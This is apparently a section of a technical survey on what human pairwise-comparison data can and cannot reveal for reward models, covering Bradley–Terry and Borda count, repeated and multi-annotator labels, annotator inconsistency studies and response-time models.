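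| Describing groups with different tastes | A random utility model with separate scores for each group | Anonymous comparisons may not reveal the groups |
| Representing preferences that cycle | A general preference model | There is no single score, and it needs more data |

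## What comparison data can and cannot reveal

Some questions about human choice remain unanswered no matter how many comparisons a developer collects. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. The usual data for reward models, with one anonymous label per comparison, identify little about how people choose.

### A second label

Suppose a reward model predicts a probability of 0.5 for every comparison in two large sets of retirement cards. In the split set, every choice probability is 0.5. In the one-sided set, half of the choice probabilities are 1 and half are 0, but the model does not distinguish the two halves. Its predictions are right on average for both sets. A better model could predict every label in the one-sided set, but no model could do better on the split set.

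With one label per comparison, the split set and the one-sided set produce the same data, because half of the labels in each favour the first response and the model finds no pattern in them. A second label from another annotator distinguishes the sets, since the two labels disagree half the time in the split set and never in the one-sided set. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) makes the same argument with X-rays. A model may give a 50 per cent chance that a bone needs a cast because the scans are ambiguous, or because it can't separate the clear cases from each other. A second doctor's opinion on each scan would show which explanation is correct.

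The second label also gives numbers for cases in between. Two independent labels on a comparison with choice probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If D is the rate of disagreement across a set and m is the share of labels that favour the first response, then

average of p(1 − p) = D/2

variance of p across the set = m(1 − m) − D/2.

The upper line is choice randomness, measured as variance, and the lower line is the ignorance of a model that makes the same prediction for every comparison in the set. If half of the choice probabilities are 0.9 and half are 0.1, two labels for the same comparison disagree 18 per cent of the time, so randomness is 0.09 and ignorance is 0.16. These figures come from people's choices, while the matching figures in the opening section were two reward models' own estimates.

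Two labels per comparison are not enough to measure randomness as entropy. Suppose 36 per cent of the comparisons in a set are even splits and the rest are unanimous, half in each direction. Two labels on the same comparison disagree 18 per cent of the time, as in the set of 0.9s and 0.1s, but the average entropy is 0.36 bits rather than 0.47. More labels per comparison narrow the range of entropies that fit the data. Ahdritz and colleagues show that k labels per comparison determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ, known as the first k moments. A later section covers how they use this to test a model's uncertainty estimates.

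A developer with only one label per comparison can still discover that a set is one-sided by training a better model that separates the two halves. But if that model fails to separate them, the developer can't conclude that people are split, because an even better model might succeed.

### What unlimited single labels determine

Suppose a developer has unlimited labels on one pair, each from a different anonymous annotator. The share of labels for each response then gives the choice probability exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that such comparisons contain no preference information beyond these probabilities, one for each pair in the data.

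Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the true choice probabilities, as measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over comparisons. This divergence is the extra penalty for using the prediction in place of the true probability. If some set of scores matches the probabilities for every pair, training finds it. If none does, the scores mispredict some pairs, and the pairs that appear most often in the data influence them most.

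The Bradley–Terry model can fit comparison data well even if people don't choose the way it assumes. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it fits exactly whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. They suggest developers can arrange this by taking the winners from a good generator and the losers from a bad one. A response's score is then the natural logarithm of the ratio between how often the good generator writes it and how often the bad one does. If the good generator writes golf jokes four times as often as the bad one, and both write limericks equally often, a golf joke scores 1.39 more than a limerick and the model gives it an 80 per cent chance of winning. This probability comes from how often the generators write each response, and can arise even if no annotator has compared a joke with a limerick.

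Even when the labels do come from people, the choice probability leaves its own causes open. Suppose that 80 per cent of labels favour response A. At least three populations would produce this figure:

- Everyone picks A 80 per cent of the time.
- Four people in five always pick A, and the fifth always picks B.
- Three people in five always pick A, and the other two have no preference and click at random.

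Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out the full range of populations that fit a given choice probability. When one option in a pair is chosen 80 per cent of the time, the share of answers that mean "no preference" can be anything from zero to 40 per cent. The variance of personal choice probabilities can range from zero, when everyone has the same 80 per cent chance of choosing that option, to 0.16, when each person always makes the same choice. The maximum variance falls as the share with no preference rises. They also prove that any test for telling two such populations apart from anonymous labels will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

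Asking annotators to judge the same pair twice helps separate individual wavering from firm disagreement between people. If 80 per cent of choices favour one response, two different annotators will disagree 32 per cent of the time. One annotator's two answers will also differ 32 per cent of the time if everyone has the same 80 per cent chance of choosing that response, but will never differ if everyone has a firm preference. The difference between the two disagreement rates is twice the variance in annotators' probabilities of choosing that response, so it directly measures how much their preferences vary.

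In the population where two in five people click at random, an annotator's two answers to the same comparison disagree 20 per cent of the time. A mixture of firm and wavering annotators could produce the same rate, so measuring how many people have no preference requires another kind of data, such as clicks on a "no preference" button. These results assume that the two answers are independent given the annotator's tastes, which is false if people remember what they chose. They also assume that people without a preference choose each response equally often when forced to choose.

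### Ranking by average win rate

A reward model has to combine different people's preferences into one set of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training does this by a voting rule called Borda count. In their version, a response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other responses. They assume unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

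The reason is fairly simple. Training stops when no small change to any score would reduce the loss. Leaving aside a small penalty that keeps the scores finite, this happens when, for every response a,

sum over b of P_model(a over b) = sum over b of P_people(a over b),

where b runs over the other responses. The model's average win rate for each response therefore matches the real one. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so it must also have a higher average win rate among people.

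The retirement cards from the previous section show what can go wrong. The table compares their choice frequencies with the best Bradley–Terry fit to all three pairs.

| Pair | People | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected joke over original joke | 95% | 81% |
| Corrected joke over sincere verse | 57% | 71% |
| Sincere verse over original joke | 50% | 64% |

The model scores the sincere verse higher than the original joke, although people like them equally, because people strongly prefer the corrected version of the joke to the original. The model's estimates of choice randomness are also wrong. For the choice between the two versions of the joke, it estimates 0.70 bits, while the true figure is 0.29 bits.

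If the developer removed the corrected joke, the other two cards would tie, so the ranking depends on which responses the developer happens to compare. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) examine this for direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They note that similar conclusions hold for reward models. In one of their examples, raising a third response's share of the comparisons from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two.

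They also estimated how strongly people with different political leanings preferred each answer to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, then computed Borda rankings under different mixes of comparisons. Changing the mix could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. The survey respondents had not compared answers, so the result relies on a model that turns their responses into preferences. Still, it suggests that the problem is common outside constructed examples.

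Borda count also gives annotators a reason to answer strategically. An annotator who wants the sincere verse to win can vote against its strongest rival in every comparison, even when they prefer the rival to the other card. Labels chosen this way do not measure the annotator's preferences.

### Strength of preference

An alternative to Borda count is average utility, the value of a response averaged over everyone it might affect. The two can disagree, as in the college admissions example, where only the low-income 20 per cent of customers want information about the Pell Grant. Suppose the grant response is worth 10 units more than the alternative to each low-income customer and 1 unit less to everyone else. Its average advantage is

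0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

By average utility, the assistant should mention the grant. By Borda count, which for two responses is just a majority vote, it should not.

If the grant response were worth only 2 units more to low-income customers, its average advantage would be −0.4, and leaving it out would be right by both rules. The labels would be the same, because each customer would still prefer the same response. No method can produce the correct ranking from these labels in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any method of learning from comparisons with hidden context gets the average-utility ranking wrong for some population. In this example, even recording each customer's income wouldn't help, because a customer who always picks the better response makes the same choices whether it is slightly better or much better.

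Siththaranjan and colleagues use an identity to show how the rules differ. In average utility, each person contributes the value a response has for them, whereas in Borda count they contribute the response's percentile among all the responses they could have received. A life-changing response and an excellent one can both rank near the top of a person's list, so Borda count gives strong preferences less weight. The paper points out that this isn't always a fault, since a rule that gives full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous if a few people have them for something harmful.

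The two rankings agree if the gap between a response's value to a random person and its average value has the same distribution for every response, is independent across responses, and can take small values in either direction. Independent Gaussian noise with equal variance on every response meets these conditions. The college example does not, because the value of the grant response varies widely between customers, while the value of other content probably varies much less.

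People tend to choose more consistently when they care more, but anonymous labels don't show how consistent each person is, so the noise in the choices can't be used to tell how much each person cares. The table describes two populations that choose between the grant response and other content, with margins calculated using the Bradley–Terry formula.

| | Population with a keen minority | Population with a hostile minority |
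|---|---|---|
| How often the majority (80%) pick the grant response | 40% | 60% |
| How often the minority (20%) pick it | 90% | 10% |
| Overall choice probability | 50% | 50% |
| Average reward margin | +0.12 | −0.12 |

The grant response is better on average for the first population and worse for the second, but the two populations produce identical anonymous labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any smooth curve that turns margins into choice probabilities, the ranking by average reward cannot be learned without information about annotators.

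They also prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of reward margins between people from anonymous comparisons. An M-estimator is any method that chooses a model by minimising an average loss over the data, which covers almost all machine learning, and "consistently" means that its estimate approaches the truth as the data grow. For example, two populations that each pick A 80 per cent of the time overall produce training data that look the same, but their variances can differ. If everyone in the first picks A 80 per cent of the time, everyone's margin is 1.39 and the variance is zero. If half of the second pick A 65 per cent of the time and the other half 95 per cent, the margins are 0.62 and 2.94 and the variance is 1.35.

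Linking two labels from each person on the same pair is enough to approximate the variance of margins across people. The linked labels identify the variance of personal choice probabilities, which is then divided by the square of the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. For the population of 65s and 95s, using the slope at the true average margin gives about 1.5, reasonably close to the true value of 1.35. A developer would also have to estimate the average margin, and the approximation gets worse as people differ more.

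### Models that output a spread

Some reward models, as the opening section mentioned, treat each score as a random draw from a bell curve. Such a Gaussian model gives every response a mean r and a standard deviation s, and its prediction is

P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

which is the previous section's Thurstone formula without the correlation. It might seem that training such a model on comparisons would reveal how much people disagree about each response. However, very different means and standard deviations can produce the same prediction.

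| Margin between means | Standard deviation of A | Standard deviation of B | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 76% |

The first two rows agree because scores have meaning only in units of noise, as they do for Bradley–Terry. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's predictions stay the same if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive number, or if a constant is added to every mean. A standard deviation of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a developer can't use larger standard deviations as evidence that one model captures more disagreement than another.

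The bottom row of the table moves nearly all of the spread from A to B. Labels on this pair alone can't rule that out, but comparisons with other responses might. That would take at least four responses, because four responses have six pairs, and fixing the level and scale of their scores leaves six unknown means and standard deviations in total. Most responses appear in only one comparison, though, so the division of spread between A and B depends on how the neural network generalises from other responses, which may not match how people feel about these two.

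When the two means are equal, the formula gives 50 per cent whatever the standard deviations are, so labels on these pairs carry no information about the spread. For example, a pair of bland cards that everyone finds equally acceptable and a pair that divides people bitterly can both have a margin of zero. Fang and colleagues determine the level and scale with extra labels that rate each response against two quality thresholds, as a later section describes.

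### Repeated answers from the same person

We can learn more from repeated answers because they show how consistent each person is. Suppose everyone in the populations with a keen and a hostile minority compares the grant response with other content several times, independently each time.

| Share of people who pick the grant response | Keen minority | Hostile minority |
|---|---|---|
| Once out of one | 50% | 50% |
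| Twice out of two | 29% | 29% |
| Three times out of three | 19.7% | 17.3% |

Two answers per person are enough to show that people differ, since people who were all equally likely to pick either response would pick the grant response twice only 25 per cent of the time. A third answer is needed to show whether the minority strongly favours or strongly opposes the response. The difference is small, so detecting it reliably would take several thousand people.

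*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repeats are necessary in general. It studies the ranking of chatbots by average utility over users and tasks, but the same mathematics applies to ranking responses. With d repeats, the probability of any sequence of answers from one person is a polynomial of degree at most d in that person's choice probability. The data therefore depend only on the first d moments of the distribution of choice probabilities. Two populations can share these moments and still have average margins of opposite sign, as the keen and hostile minorities do when d is 2.

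The number of repeats needed depends on Δ, the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. Aiyer and Shao prove that a number proportional to log(1/Δ) is necessary and sufficient to recover the ranking, so making Δ ten times smaller adds only a fixed number of repeats per person.

Each repeat helps because the log-odds of a choice probability p can be written as an infinite sum:

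log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ) / k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The probability that a person picks the same option k times in a row is pᵏ, so d repeats are enough to estimate the first d terms. The remaining terms shrink exponentially as d grows, as long as nobody's choice probability is too close to 0 or 1.

A simpler method estimates each person's margin from their own answers, limits it to the allowed range, and averages over people. For a gap of Δ, it needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats, so a gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many. The limit causes this because, when a person's true margin is already at the maximum, random errors can only push the estimate down, and averaging over more people doesn't remove that bias.

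Aiyer and Shao also give a method that draws the number of repeats at random for each person. Some people answer many times, but the average number stays constant however small the gap is. In their simulations with gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, the average ranged from 1 to 2.24.

These results come with strong assumptions. Each person's choices on each task must follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a known noise level that is the same for everyone. Repeats must be independent. Utilities must lie between 0 and 1, but people's tastes can otherwise differ in any way. The number of people must also be large, growing roughly as 1/Δ².

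Strong preferences can still require many repeats. A formula in one of the proofs bounds the error caused by stopping after d repeats. If the largest possible utility difference gives a choice probability of 73 per cent, ten repeats keep this error below about 0.02. If it gives 99.3 per cent, the formula requires about 330 repeats for the same error bound, though a better method or a sharper analysis might reduce this number.

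The assumption of a known, shared noise level is the most doubtful. Suppose low-income customers choose the grant response 90 per cent of the time because they read more carefully than other customers, not because they care more. Their repeated choices would look the same in either case, so the method would wrongly infer that they have a stronger preference.

### Choices among three or more

Asking people to choose among three responses can, under some conditions, replace collecting repeated choices from the same person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study a population in which each person makes only one choice. They start with a counterexample for pairs. If half of the people have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if nobody had a preference.

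Choices among three options can distinguish divided preferences from indifference when pairwise comparisons cannot. Suppose half of people give a sentimental card, a plain card and a comic card scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, just as it would if nobody had a preference. But when people choose among all three, the previous section's formula for several options gives 44 per cent for the sentimental card, 44 per cent for the comic card and 12 per cent for the plain one. If nobody had a preference, each card would get a third of the choices.

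Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier econometrics result to show that such choices identify the whole distribution of tastes. The result assumes that each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of the response's known features, that only the weights differ between people, and that the features vary enough across the data.

Pairwise comparisons can sometimes be enough to identify a mixture of preferences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, consider a population with two types of people, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. With n responses, there are n(n − 1)/2 choice probabilities, each giving one equation. The 2n − 1 unknowns are n − 1 margins for each type and the share of people in the first type. Four responses give 6 equations for 7 unknowns, and five give 10 equations for 9.

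Zhang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique for five or more responses, except in rare special cases such as the population with opposite tastes. Counting equations alone doesn't prove this. Four responses are enough when the data are choices among three responses or full rankings under the Plackett–Luce model.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility results. Those results allow for any population, while here the researcher already knows that there are two types and how each one chooses. A developer rarely knows either of these things, and rarely has five responses to one prompt compared in every combination. Even with full rankings, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) warns researchers to interpret the fitted types carefully, because different mixtures can fit the same rankings.

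Without these assumptions, one choice or ranking per person also can't show whether people waver or firmly disagree with each other. In the three-card example, half of the people might always love sentiment and half always hate it. Or everyone might be in a sentimental mood on half of their days and a comic mood on the rest. Each person answers only once, so both populations produce the same answers. The assumed formula for one person's noise rules out the second population by allowing each person only one set of scores. If that formula is wrong, a researcher may mistake people's changing moods for different types of people.

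### What each kind of data identifies

The table assumes unlimited data of each kind and independent answers.

| Data | What they identify | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One label on each comparison | The average choice probability among comparisons that the model treats alike | Whether those comparisons are split or one-sided |
| Two labels on each comparison, from different annotators | How much choice probabilities vary among those comparisons | Average entropy, and whether people waver or differ |
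| Many anonymous labels on one pair | Its choice probability | Within-person or between-person variation, and strength of preference |
| The same, plus two answers from each annotator | The variance of choice probabilities between people | Which response is better on average, and how many people have no preference |
| A "no preference" option | The share of answers that express no preference | Whether people waver or differ |
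| d answers from each annotator | The first d moments of personal choice probabilities | Average utility, unless everyone has the same known noise level and d is large enough |
| One choice among three responses from each person | The distribution of tastes, if scores are weighted sums of known features and the noise has the assumed form | Whether types are people or moods, if the noise has another form |
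| Pairwise comparisons used to train a Gaussian reward model | Margins relative to the combined spread of the two responses | The level and scale of the scores, and any spread on evenly split pairs |

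## Collecting labels that separate the sources of variation

A developer who wants to know why labels vary has to plan for it before labelling starts, because nobody can work out the reasons afterwards from single anonymous labels.

The extra work can be modest, because only a random sample of the comparisons needs the additions in the table. Most can still get one label each.

| Addition | What it isolates |
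|---|---|
| A label from a second annotator | All choice randomness, whatever its cause |
| Another label from the same annotator after a delay | Variation within one person |
| Reversed order of the responses on half of the repeats | The effect of a response's position on the screen |
| A permanent code for each annotator | Differences between people, including how fast and how carefully they work |
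| Buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell" | Answers that express no preference |
| A few pairs with an obvious winner | Careless clicking |

The developer should repeat a random sample of comparisons. If they repeat only the ones that look contentious, the results will apply to those comparisons and not to the whole dataset.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used several of these additions. Eight annotators rated the similarity of two chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Some pairs reappeared after a delay in reversed order, and others contained the same response twice to check attention. The repeated ratings stayed within one point of the originals. This shows that the design is practical, but it is weaker evidence of how stable preferences are, because similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference.

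### From agreement rates to variances

Suppose annotators choose between the golf joke and the sincere verse for the retirement card. Half of them choose the joke with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A random annotator therefore chooses the joke with probability 0.5, and the label has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One person's labels have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is the within-person part. Each person's probability differs from the average by 0.3, so the between-person part is 0.3² = 0.09, and the two parts add up to 0.25.

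A person from either half gives the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people from the same half also agree 68 per cent of the time, but two from opposite halves agree 32 per cent of the time. Two random annotators therefore agree 50 per cent of the time.

In practice the developer observes only the agreement rates and has to work backwards. If S is the rate at which people agree with themselves and T is the rate at which two different people agree, then

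within-person variance = (1 − S)/2

between-person variance = (S − T)/2

total variance = (1 − T)/2.

With S = 0.68 and T = 0.50, these give 0.16, 0.09 and 0.25 again. Other rates would point to different populations:

| Same person agrees | Different people agree | Within | Between | A population that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | Everyone chooses at random |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | Two equal camps with firm tastes |
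| 68% | 68% | 0.16 | 0 | Everyone picks the joke 80% of the time |

The formulas also hold for averages over many comparisons. If annotators can declare a tie, the developer can score a vote for the joke as 1, a tie as ½ and a vote for the verse as 0. The developer then replaces each disagreement rate with the average squared difference between two labels, so a change from the joke to a tie counts a quarter as much as a change from the joke to the verse.

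Memory can distort the results. If annotators repeat a fifth of their earlier answers from memory, self-agreement rises from 68 to 74 per cent and the estimated within-person variance falls from 0.16 to 0.13. A longer delay reduces this problem but gives tastes more time to change, which the formulas count as within-person variation.

Screen position also affects which response annotators pick. Suppose each annotator's chance of picking a response is 10 percentage points higher when it appears first and 10 points lower when it appears second. Self-agreement in the example is then 70 per cent when the order stays the same and 66 per cent when it is reversed. In general, if the shift is b, the gap between the two rates is 4b². If the order is random and annotators share the same position bias, they also pick the first response more than half the time, 60 per cent in this case. But if half the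 annotators favour the first response and half favour the second, that share is 50 per cent and only repeated comparisons reveal the bias.

Pairs with an obvious winner help to measure carelessness. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe an annotator who is attentive with some probability and otherwise clicks at random. Half of the random clicks on an obvious pair will be wrong, so an error rate of 5 per cent implies that 10 per cent of clicks are random. That much carelessness would turn the personal probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.77 and 0.23, raising the within-person variance to 0.177 and lowering the between-person variance to 0.073. Dividing 0.073 by 0.9², the square of the attentive share, recovers the original 0.09.

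Liu and colleagues conclude that check questions should have a highly certain answer and look like ordinary tasks. In their experiments with paid annotators, such questions were better at revealing how people were working than the usual survey check of telling them which answer to select. Certainty matters because if a check question is partly a matter of taste, the developer will end up dismissing people for holding a minority preference.

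### How often people repeat their choices

The most direct evidence on chatbot responses comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same language model wrote both answers but had access to memories about the participant for only one. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

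| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The overall rate happens to match the worked example and would give a within-person variance of 0.16. This estimate is rough because, with 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be between 57 and 79 per cent, even before accounting for the comparisons coming from just ten people. The gap between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction but could be due to chance alone.

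Participants could also answer "about the same", and did so in 18 per cent of the main comparisons. The study counts a change from a preference to a tie as a disagreement, so some of the remaining 32 per cent may not be reversals. If ties were equally common on the repeats, and participants forced to pick would have kept their original choice in half of them, agreement would have been about 77 per cent and the within-person variance about 0.12. The study can't provide a between-person variance, because everyone judged answers to their own questions and no two people labelled the same pair.

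The study excluded slight preferences when training and testing its reward model because people repeated them so inconsistently. This makes sense for testing accuracy, but a developer who wants to estimate choice randomness should keep these comparisons, which probably contain the most of it.

The study also describes the model's accuracy of 72.8 per cent as approaching the repeat agreement of 73.9 per cent. But repeat agreement isn't necessarily the highest accuracy a model can reach. If people pick their favourite in each pair 85 per cent of the time, they agree with themselves about 74 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicted the favourite would be right 85 per cent of the time. The limit is as low as 74 per cent only if people are perfectly consistent on some pairs and choose completely at random on the rest.

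Individuals can waver this much even when the overall result is very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare chatbot responses containing advertisements, with the order randomised and ties allowed. It repeatedly split the preference labels into random halves and found that the two halves gave nearly the same overall preferences, with a reliability of 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they were not. If everyone picked A 60 per cent of the time, two groups of 500 people would both report close to 60 per cent, but each person would give the same answer twice only 52 per cent of the time. A high split-half reliability therefore shows that there are enough labels to measure the average, but it is very weak evidence of individual consistency.

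### Inconsistent ratings in existing datasets

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistency in two datasets that use ratings from 0 to 100. People rated chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers found pairs of similar items rated by the same annotator, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

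| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference between scores | 23.7 | 16.3 |

In PRISM, the median annotator's consistency was far below the overall rate, presumably because the annotators with the most pairs were also the most consistent.

These rates can't be used directly in the formulas above, because a rating can change without the preference changing. Someone who scores two responses 60 and 50 on Monday and 90 and 80 on Friday has raised both by 30 points but still prefers the same one. In PluriHarms the paired prompts also differed in wording, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. The other three pairs, which they judged equivalent, give a cleaner test. On these, 16.7 per cent of the rating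 pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of it.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not just noise that averages out.

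That conclusion may be right, but the comparison has other possible explanations. An annotator who scores nearly every prompt above 90 has little room for a 15-point difference, so harsh raters may look consistent for that reason alone. Removing inconsistent annotators may also remove people who are sincerely more lenient, and using fewer raters will flip some close verdicts whoever is removed. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by screening annotators for them.

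### Answers that express no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels reflect no preference at all. They borrow the idea from Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many survey respondents gave almost random answers when asked the same political question at different times. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Their evidence from chatbot data consists of 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted the cases by hand:

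| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference made up on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Error in doing the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

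The 57 per cent is a share of cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so it does not measure how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The researchers also used the type of content to classify the cases. They counted an inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude because people have little reason to prefer one greeting to another. They usually counted an inconsistent score for a controversial answer as a preference made up on the spot. The finding that generic content produces non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the method.

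Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the types of variation call for different treatment: a developer should drop or downweight a label with no preference behind it, improve the question if its wording determined the answer, and keep a weak preference. They accept that if someone picks A in 75 per cent of contexts, it is reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. They also discuss whether a richer noise model could account for all of this variation, and accept that such models are available. A Bradley–Terry model can have a separate noise level for each annotator or item, and the model of Liu and colleagues already includes random clicking. But a single noise term would hide the differences between labels that need different treatment.

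The reply seems right about predicting labels. Someone with no preference and someone who is exactly torn both pick A half of the time, so one probability describes them equally well. The distinction matters more when deciding what to do, because a person with no preference would presumably be happy with either response. But as the previous section explained, no noise model can estimate from choices alone how many people have no preference, so the dispute is mostly about which data to collect. Wording and order effects strengthen the case for collecting more, since a noise model can correct for them only if the dataset records which wording and order each annotator saw.

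A tie button is the simplest way to collect such data, although "equally good" can mean that both responses are fine or that the annotator doesn't care. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided forced choices by asking 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. Three participants judged each of 107 prompts, most of them on topics where cultural or religious background might affect the answer. For 79 per cent of the prompts, two or more responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants.

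This shows that people often find several responses acceptable, which a forced choice would hide. It is weaker evidence that they agree on which responses are acceptable. The participants accepted 65 per cent of the responses they rated. If each rating were drawn independently at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of the prompts would have met the same condition.

### Why annotators disagree with each other

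*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets with several labels per comparison. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five each. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39 per cent of the MultiPref comparisons and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 ones, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

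The researchers read samples of these comparisons and identified ten causes of disagreement, which fall into four groups. Disagreement over a comparison can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Group | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
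| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing because the task is beyond the chatbot | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual mistakes and broken outputs | 14% | 24% |

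Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotation error. The table makes this plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. Three of the researchers independently classified new examples and agreed moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

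Disagreement that has a plausible reason also may not come from differences between people. If four annotators share the same taste and each picks the better response 90 per cent of the time, they will disagree on 34 per cent of comparisons, which is close to the rate in MultiPref. An annotator might also prefer the long answer when they have time to read and the short one when they are tired. Researchers would need to ask the same annotators again to tell these possibilities apart.

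Between-person variance can be large because annotators interpret the question differently, even if they want the same things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would choose consistently when comparisons were repeated, so the formulas would count their disagreement as a difference in taste. A developer could detect this problem with the instructions by asking a few annotators to explain their choices or by testing a more specific question on the same comparisons.

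### What response times can add

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough to choose. The evidence starts at zero, and after time t it equals

μt + W(t),

where μ is the strength of the preference for response A and W(t) is random noise (Brownian motion) that averages zero. The person picks A when the evidence reaches a threshold a, or B when it reaches −a.

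Let Y be 1 if the person picks A and −1 if they pick B, and let T be the time they take. At the moment of choice the evidence equals a or −a, so

aY = μT + W(T).

The noise still averages zero at the moment of choice. Averaging both sides over many decisions therefore gives

a × average Y = μ × average T,

μ/a = average choice / average time.

The same model gives the probability of choosing A as 1 / (1 + e^(−2aμ)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward margin of 2aμ. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses these two results to add response times to ordinary reward modelling. The table shows both results when a is 1.

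| Strength μ | Share choosing A | Average choice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.69 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Doubling the preference strength from 2 to 4 hardly changes the choices, and a developer would need hundreds of labels to detect the change from choices alone, but it halves the average response time. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise found that response times help most when preferences are strong and add little when they are weak.

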